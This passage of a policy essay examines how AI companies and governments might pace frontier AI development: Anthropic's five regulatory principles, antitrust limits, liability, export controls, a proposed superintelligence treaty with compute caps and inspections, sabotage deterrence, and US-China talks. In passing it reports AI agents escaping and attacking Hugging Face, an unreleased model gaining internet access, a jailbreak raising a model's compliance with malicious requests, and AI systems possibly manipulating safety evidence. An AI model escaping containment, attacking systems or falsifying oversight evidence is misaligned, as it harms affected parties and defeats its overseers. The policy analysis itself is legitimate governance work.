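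The gap may already matter. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor was close.

To know whether its conditions hold, Anthropic would have to find out what its competitors are training in private, how capable those models are and whether the arguments for their safety are sound. It admits that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgement. Competitors could help by publishing risk reports that outsiders have checked against the unredacted evidence. But Anthropic would still decide whether the evidence was strong enough, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to decide it isn't.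 An inspector with access to every company would be a better judge.

If every company copied the promise to match careful competitors, they could all keep their promises and still lack strong safeguards. Each would have to keep its safeguards if all the others had them, but if none did, no promise would take effect. An assurance contract avoids this problem because it takes effect once enough companies sign it, even if none of them has strong safeguards yet.

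### The antitrust obstacle

A signed contract between AI companies could be illegal, even if its aims are good. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by rivals to produce less or release later is close to the textbook case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, the society argued, price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous, and AI companies would have to make much the same argument to defend a joint pause.

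An agreement on common safety tests would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law, since courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared standard against any harm to competition. An agreement that only limits the speed of development is riskier, and even a public offer to slow down if rivals do might look like an invitation to collude. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who expects a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues, among other difficulties.

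A government can remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting a particular agreement or by ordering each company to slow down, which requires no agreement between them. Competitors are also free to lobby together for such an order.

### A petition from the staff

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz cites a count that puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

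The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, which probably helps explain why so many could sign. Their statement mainly helps reduce distrust. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In a stag hunt, common knowledge helps because each company can be more confident that the others want to cooperate and know that it does too. But signing required little of the signatories, so it doesn't show who would accept a binding limit.

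Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about the safety of a bridge as sharply as they disagree about AI, it would be closed at once. That is surely true, but a bridge has an authority that can close it, and the signatories were asking for someone to create a similar authority for AI.

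### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei explicitly calls for legislation. He argues that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company that defects could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists Amodei's five principles. The last column of the table gives an assessment of what each principle would do.

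| Principle | What it would require | Obstacle it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Distrust |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or a licensed third party tests the model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Free-riding |
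| Embedded evaluators | Outside inspectors get roughly the access that employees have | Distrust |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | Free-riding |
| Pacing the frontier | The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Free-riding and the lure of the prize |

A law deals with free-riding by making precautions mandatory, as the ice hockey league did with helmets. But companies pursuing the prize will still have reason to break the law unless they expect to lose more by doing so than they could win. A fine of a few million dollars would not deter a company that hoped to dominate the world economy, but an agency that could halt a training run might.

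The power over training is a new part of Amodei's proposal. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the *deployment* of a model over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. By November he also wanted the government to be able to stop companies from training a model or using it internally. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train and thinks it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Officials could abuse this power, so Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

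### Inspectors on the premises

The other rules can't work if companies can break them without being detected. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, found embedded evaluation the most familiar of the five principles, because the Federal Reserve and other supervisors keep examiners on site.

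In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing only if they detect a rival's cheating soon enough. An evaluator who sees training runs as they happen could cut the time it takes to detect cheating from months to days. A company might also trust an evaluator's report on a rival more than the rival's own word, and the rival could prove its restraint without showing its methods to competitors.

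However, bank examiners have legal powers, while a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave when their findings become inconvenient. Such evaluators can publicly report that a company is cheating, but they depend on somebody else to stop it. Even supervisors with legal powers can fail to get problems fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them.

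### Waiting periods

The speed limit on self-improvement might be the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggested for the whole industry. The wait is meant to keep each new model from immediately starting work on the next one. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he does not think AI models can yet build their successors without human help, but he expects that they could soon.

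One attraction of making every company wait equally long is that it doesn't change who is ahead. If one company finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally capable one in March, a 60-day wait lets the first start using its model for research in March and the second in May, still two months apart. A leader that would never wait two months alone therefore keeps its lead under the rule, provided both companies obey it.

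The rule would be hard to police. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements, none of them significant. Inspectors would also have to separate research that makes models more capable from safety research, which Anthropic's own version of the rule still allows during the wait. The same model may write code that serves both purposes.

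### Limit the computers or judge the model?

In September, Amodei suggested two ways to control the pace of AI development across all frontier companies. They were to limit the computing power companies use for capabilities research, or to block any model that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers the second, run by a qualified agency, because it rewards companies for making models safer and not merely for slowing down.

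The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, favours "compute reallocation", in which a state would cap the percentage of computing power that goes to research and development. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites this proposal as an example of how a state could pace AI.

There is a good case for such a cap. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity before a dangerous model exists, without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's players cooperated far better when they knew the target, and a cap gives every company a known target, even if nobody is sure it is the right one. A cap also directly limits research computing, which drives the race in Gan's model. A company that stays under its cap can sell its remaining computing power to customers, so it gives up less revenue than it would by switching the machines off.

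But a cap becomes less effective over time. Suppose a company uses 60% of its computers for research and the law allows 20%, so its research computing falls to a third of what it was. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, the company will be able to get the same results from the smaller share after about 13 months. If it also doubles its total number of chips, this will take only about five months. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, though efficiency might improve more slowly once researchers had fewer computers to experiment on.

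A rule based on safety arguments adjusts by itself, because it lets a company go as fast as it likes so long as the company can show that its safeguards have kept up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* calls something close to this "pacing." Anthropic says a safety argument for its most capable models should establish, among other things, that neither insiders, including the chief executive, nor even teams backed by leading states could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. It should also establish that nobody has trained dangerous goals into the model, by accident or on purpose.

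Somebody must then decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may have very different ideas of sound risk assessment, and thinks third parties with authority over all the leading developers should probably judge. It also warns that by this stage AI systems may be producing much of the evidence behind the argument, and may be able to manipulate it. A chip count is a cruder measure of danger, but it would be much harder for a model to falsify.

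A cap could slow AI development while regulators learn to judge safety arguments, and companies whose arguments succeed could be exempted from it. Neither the cap nor the exemptions would do much good if regulators lacked people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the companies.

### What governments have proposed

On 29 September 2026, six large technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Amodei adds that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may reduce distrust a little if companies let outside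 auditors report what they find, but it gives no company a reason to slow down and does not penalize free riders. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Legislators had gone further by late November, though only on paper. Hashim and colleagues describe these proposals:

| Proposal | What it contains | Status on 20 November 2026 |
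|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act 2.0 (Congress) | National minimum rules for AI, with recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk | Representative Lori Trahan had outlined a revised version |
| SAFE AI Act (Congress) | A separate AI safety bill | Representatives Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy had previewed it |
| California's report on safety standards | State power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns, with independent monitors in the laboratories | Recommendations only; the governor-elect promised to work on them with the legislature from January |

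Bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors of both federal bills will probably have to reintroduce them in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. A spokesperson for the Democrats' Senate leader has called AI a top priority. But President Trump can veto what they pass, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to do so. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans will cooperate after seeing the consequences of doing nothing.

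California can pass a law without the president's signature, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Hashim thinks the states offer the best chance of fast action. A state rule would be weaker than a national one if companies could avoid it by moving their training elsewhere. Congress could also override it. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that any federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

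### Making the prize smaller and the failure dearer

Rules forbid companies to race, while two other measures would make them less inclined to race. Tan examined both as remedies for his "suicide region", in which developers deploy even though they expect to be worse off.

The first is liability. It doesn't cancel out as the shared disaster does, because only the developer whose system failed has to pay. Take the earlier example, in which a system has an 80% chance of working, costs 10 to build and would cost each of two developers 1,000 if it failed. The developers race for any prize above 12.5, whereas a planner who counted both losses would hold out for 512.5. If the developer at fault owed a further L, it would race only for prizes above:

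(10 + 0.2L)/0.8

At L = 1,000 this is 262.5. At L = 2,000 it is 512.5, the same as the planner's figure. That match fits Tan's condition that liability must reach 2D, twice the loss a disaster inflicts on one developer.

That condition is hard to meet. If D is the loss of everything a developer has, the developer can't pay twice that, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Tan accepts that courts could not enforce liability after an existential disaster, but argues that liability would still deter developers beforehand, because a company deploying a system can't tell whether a failure would be survivable and would have to pay if it was. A government could strengthen this effect by making companies buy insurance or deposit money in advance.

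Amodei would keep existing liability law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and he would not let companies escape liability by complying with AI regulations. This would deter companies less than Tan's approach, because a careful developer whose system failed anyway might owe nothing. Amodei does not think liability could ensure safety without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

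Prize-sharing reduces the incentive to race by narrowing the gap between first and second place. A company might sign a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits, with some going to the runner-up. In the example, racing stops being worthwhile once the gap falls to 12.5, because a winner has only an 80% chance of collecting the difference and must spend 10 to compete. If the two developers divide a fixed prize of 100, the winner can still keep about 56.

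Profit-sharing is the only one of these measures that directly reduces the temptation to win, and Tan suggests it mainly for the end of the race. He expects inspections to slow developers while they are building their systems, but to become less reliable near the finish, when one developer may be tempted to break away. Profit-sharing still depends on the winner paying, and by then the winner may be too powerful for any court to compel. Money is also easier to share than fame or military strength. And a developer that races because it thinks its rival would destroy the world won't stop for a share of the profits.

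### Speed limits, aircraft and safety cars

People who propose these rules often compare them to safety rules that everyone already accepts. These comparisons fit better than the seat belt comparison because the accepted rules also bind other people. But each accepted rule has an enforcer and addresses a hazard that people understand.

Police enforce speed limits on roads, drivers can read their speed from a dial, and engineers know how far a car travels before it stops. An AI speed limit would need an agency to enforce it and an agreed measure of progress. The danger would be harder to locate. Häggström raises this objection with his image of a car near the Grand Canyon in fog, whose driver doesn't know where the edge is. Whether slowing down helps depends on how far he can see. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour and 28 metres from 50. If the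 driver can see 40 metres ahead, slowing to 50 saves him, but if he can see only one metre, as Häggström imagines, almost any speed is too fast. Similarly, an AI speed limit would only delay a disaster unless safety tests can reveal a dangerous capability early enough for companies to stop.

In June, Amodei compared AI to aircraft and called for regulators modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can keep an unsafe aeroplane out of service. He proposed that either an agency or authorised private organisations test frontier models. Aviation shows the risk of private testing. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators also needed decades of accidents to learn how aircraft fail. AI regulators have had far less to learn from, and the worst AI accident might leave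 nobody to investigate it. Grounding an aeroplane keeps it from crashing, but withholding a model may not keep it safe, since OpenAI's research model gained internet access while still unreleased. Amodei himself expects the comparison to stop applying, perhaps soon, when the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the pauses of summer 2026 with a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car after an accident and may not overtake. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement. In motor racing, officials decide when to send out the safety car and penalise anyone who passes it. They can see the wreck, and they restart the race when marshals have cleared it. Nobody yet has the job of ordering AI companies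 to slow down or of deciding when the danger has passed.

A safety car also bunches the field together, so the leader loses a lead that may have taken an hour to build. Drivers accept this because they agreed to the rule before the race, when none of them knew who would be in front. AI companies might likewise find it easier to agree now on what would trigger a slowdown than to negotiate after one of them has pulled ahead.

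### Do such rules protect the incumbents?

Critics suspect that leading companies want regulation to keep others out, a charge Siegler mentions. Hashim and colleagues report that in November critics, including people on opposite sides of the AI debate, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

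Amodei also answers no to Karpf's question, since he wants Congress to make the rules and an agency to enforce them. Parekh notes that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up with a small model would face no compulsory tests or waiting period. Anthropic likewise recommends in its policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary work. The leaders would therefore bear nearly all the burden, and an exempt company could gain on them by up to 60 or 90 days each time the leaders had to wait.

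This reply works for small companies but less well for a challenger that has almost caught up. Once it nears the frontier, it must pay for audits and lawyers that its richer rivals can easily afford, and a waiting period that applies to every company preserves those rivals' lead. Leading companies like a rule that preserves everyone's position, which makes it easier to pass but also supports the critics' objection. Legislators could reduce the problem by funding the tests with a levy on the largest companies and keeping those companies' staff off the body that sets the thresholds.

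## What would keep one country's restraint from being undone by another?

An American law could make every company in the United States wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, but it would not slow a company in Beijing. If Chinese developers used the time to catch up, the United States would have given up its lead while lowering the total risk very little. Companies can ask a government to restrain their rivals, but governments have no higher authority to ask, so they have to bargain with each other, threaten each other or find reasons to trust each other.

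### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei thinks democracies can safely slow down by as much as their lead over China, but no more. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) sets out and criticises this part of the September essay. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, Amodei argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead, which "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Those projects would take risks that American companies are careful to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

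Slowing down in this way uses up a lead (Carlsmith calls this burning the lead), so a longer lead allows more time for safety work. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which limit the advanced chips China can buy.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an analysis projecting that the total computing power of the chips produced by Huawei, a Chinese company, would be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control.

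Anthropic also argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to skip precautions, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. It cites American government tests in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards. American models complied with 8%. Anthropic would gain from weakening its Chinese competitors, but it did not run these tests.

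The argument depends heavily on how much a lead matters. Bauschard asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long. One country can have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers. If a few months' lead in models brings little military power, American companies could slow down by more than their lead without much danger. But if such a lead brings great military power, China has as strong a reason as the United States never to accept second place. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

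A country can also use up a lead only once, and even a 24-month lead would be too short if Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take.

### Keeping the lead and spending none of it

Others would give up none of the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump against slowing down. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind much American policy that whoever first builds something like AGI will win by using it to gain a strategic advantage. A country with a decisive lead could stop its rivals from building dangerous systems, or take its time because nobody could catch up, so it would not need them to hold back.

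This plan works only if the winner can control what it has built; otherwise, winning sooner just hastens the disaster. The plan also requires the loser to stand by while its rival gains the power to dominate it. And there may never be a victory after which the leader can relax. Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, says that calling the competition a "race" falsely implies a finish line. It expects an ongoing contest for advantage, in which a leader that never felt safe enough to slow down would keep taking risks.

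### Pausing before the talks

The AI Futures Project, in Lifland's account, would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, American companies should resume, but only as fast as they must to avoid losing. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

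A pause can persuade a rival that a government's fear of superintelligence is sincere. A government that was only pretending, to trick China into stopping, would be reluctant to give up months of its lead. In a stag hunt, convincing the other side that you want to cooperate may be enough to make it cooperate too.

But the pause also uses up the lead the United States would fall back on if the talks failed. If the United States starts six months ahead and negotiates for four, it has two months left, so China could gain by dragging out the talks. Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. The AI Futures Project relies on the opposite idea, that China will take American fears more seriously if the United States gives something up because of those fears.

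In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. An international treaty banned such weapons in 1972 but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

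Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better. The signal was sincere and required a sacrifice, but it failed because the other side could not check it.

Nixon's decision was still reasonable, because the United States lost little by it. American nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack, commanders doubted that germs would be much use in battle, and officials feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Renouncing the weapons was therefore fairly close to fastening a seat belt, since it served American interests whatever the Soviet Union did. The United States would lose far more by pausing AI development if a Chinese lead were as dangerous as Amodei fears,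 because it might have no other way to offset that lead.

An American pause would also need to be visible to China. A data centre that has stopped training new models and only serves customers looks much the same from a satellite as one that is still training them. China would probably need inspectors, or other evidence it trusted, before it treated the pause as real.

### A treaty against superintelligence

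Lifland would have a paused United States pursue international deals, including a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, potentially for decades. They think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty is meant to cover everyone.

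The draft limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a model and how many chips anyone may keep together without supervision.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

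DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

The chip rule makes the training rule harder to break in secret. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week but take about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a few chips in a basement could carry out a small unapproved training run but could not train a large model quickly.

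That protection would weaken as researchers found better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what about 3,900 can do now. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have produced roughly two years' worth of these gains. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or that would help people evade the checks, but it would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

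Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think letting a private company build superintelligence would carry a much greater risk of tyranny.

### How would anyone check?

Inspectors would first find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption, surprise visits, spies and whistleblowers. They would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. At monitored sites, inspectors would have continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could show what a chip was doing.

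Research is harder to count than chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments could interview them and protect anyone who reported a violation. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign that somebody had done forbidden research. The United States and China would each run their own checks, since neither would rely on the other's word.

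Nuclear arms control worked in a similar way. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a class of nearly 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. These checks reduced the incentive to cheat, because a country would probably be caught before it had built enough extra missiles to gain much. But they could not make the agreement permanent, and the United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

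AI chips resemble missile launchers in some ways that would help inspectors. They are expensive, only a few factories can make the best ones, and a frontier project needs thousands of them. But a few dozen missiles hidden from nuclear inspectors would hardly have mattered when each side had thousands, whereas one hidden AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe or give a country a decisive advantage.

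Inspectors also need to know where to look. In the 1980s, international inspectors visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared while its government pursued a bomb elsewhere. They uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War in 1991. Scher and colleagues want governments to track down existing chips for much the same reason. If monitoring covered only the chips that owners volunteered, the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

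Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written. Its main limits apply to training, however, so they insist that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, governments must also control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspection. Anthropic announced in the autumn of 2026 that AI had dramatically accelerated its own research, so the simplest version of the treaty may have come too late.

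The plan also needs political support that does not exist. Scher and colleagues accept this and propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence and make each side's activities more visible. They expect leaders to agree to a halt once those leaders understand the danger. That may be the most doubtful part of the plan, because leaders could accept that the danger is real and still disagree about its size, or trust their own country to avoid it.

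### Countries that stay out

A country outside the treaty could free-ride on everyone else's restraint, or try to build superintelligence first while the others held back. The treaty's members would offer it security and access to computing power for permitted uses. If that failed, they would refuse to sell it chips or the machines that make them, and could impose wider economic sanctions. If the country still worked towards superintelligence, they could escalate to any other means they had to disrupt the project.

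The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows how trade restrictions can make joining an agreement worthwhile. It barred members from trading in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose joining costs a country 10, and staying out costs it 1 in lost trade for each country that has joined. It does better to stay out when there are nine members but to join when there are eleven, and each country that joins raises the cost of staying out for those still outside. The trade restrictions thus turn a free-rider problem into something more like a stag hunt, in which the main task is to get enough countries to join first. Rich countries also paid much of poorer countries' compliance costs, and eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

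Ozone was an easier problem than AI, however. In 1988 the American government estimated that the limits would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if nobody else adopted them, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes they could sell. And scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air, which they can't do for AI training runs. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

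For most countries, losing access to advanced chips would be a serious penalty, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain. The threat is weaker against China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under licence, while they tried to build their own supply chain. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought the Chinese companies were probably many years behind. A coalition could therefore use trade penalties to bring in other countries after the United States and China had agreed, but such penalties are less likely to make those two agree. They would also fail against any country that expected to gain far more from superintelligence than it could lose in trade.

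### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a form of restraint, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that needs neither trust nor a treaty. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. If one country made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and in an extreme case bomb the data centres. A country that expected this would have little reason to try.

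The threat must be very reliable to work, though. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and the country has nothing else to gain or lose. Rivals would then need at least a 90% chance of stopping the project in time to make it a bad investment. If success is worth 1,000, they would need a 99% chance. They would have to notice the project early, judge correctly that it was close to success, and disable enough of its computers, which might be spread across many sites. If the progress came from better methods rather than a larger training run, they might see nothing unusual.

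Countries would also have to be willing to attack, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. A leader might well prefer a small chance of losing the AI race to a small chance of nuclear war. A rival that doubts the attack will come may carry on with its project. If the two sides disagree about what would justify an attack, one could start a war over a project that the other considered routine. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries keep data centres away from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

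Fear of attack could also lead governments to build secretly and scatter their chips, which would make the inspections in a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose much more difficult. But a country that sees its data centres as vulnerable may welcome inspections, because they would let it prove that it had nothing worth attacking.

### When building is the dangerous act

Hunter Ash's objection, that building such a system and "firing" it are the same act, applies to every comparison with nuclear weapons. It is a strong objection to relying on retaliation but a much weaker one to measures that stop a system from being built, and much of nuclear policy already consists of such measures. Inspectors monitor uranium enrichment so that other countries will learn of an attempt to make a bomb while there is still time to stop it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country's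 breakout time, the time it would need to get enough material for one weapon, to at least a year.

The breakout time for AI could be far shorter. A country that left the treaty and expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out a training run 100 times larger than the treaty's limit in about 12 days, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A run of that size might still fall short of superintelligence, but other governments would have only days to decide what to do. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose to keep the chips in their treaty so that people could go on using today's AI, and because they thought a milder treaty would be easier to agree on.

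The objection also leaves room for cooperation. If both governments were convinced that superintelligence would destroy its maker, a treaty would mainly have to reassure each that the other would also hold back. Cooperation is harder with a government that thinks other countries' superintelligence would be a disaster but its own would not.

### Where diplomacy stands

China and the United States have started talking about AI, but neither has agreed to slow down. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency,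 confirms both measures in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The incident channel could help in a few kinds of emergencies. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning might persuade China that the attack was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit either country's weapons. The first agreement to cap their long-range missiles came nine years later, and AI may advance too quickly for countries to wait that long.

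Bessent described the aims of the dialogue in November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

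Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. The agreement limits one dangerous use of AI but does not limit the development of more capable systems. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it. Earlier that week, the American government had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The timing offers some support for Amodei's view that the United States can pursue export controls and safety talks together, though neither side has yet had to give up much in the talks.

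China's stated position is that humans should control AI, but it objects to American restrictions on the chip supply. During the September visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 also called for human control, but it opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. In 2025 China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Any deal that left the export controls in place would require China to accept something it has publicly rejected for years. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, but they would then give up the advantage that Amodei wants to keep.

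Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
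- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to the inspections that a binding agreement would need. None of the four limits how fast companies may advance or penalises a country that stays out. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again. Standards may not be enough, because the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

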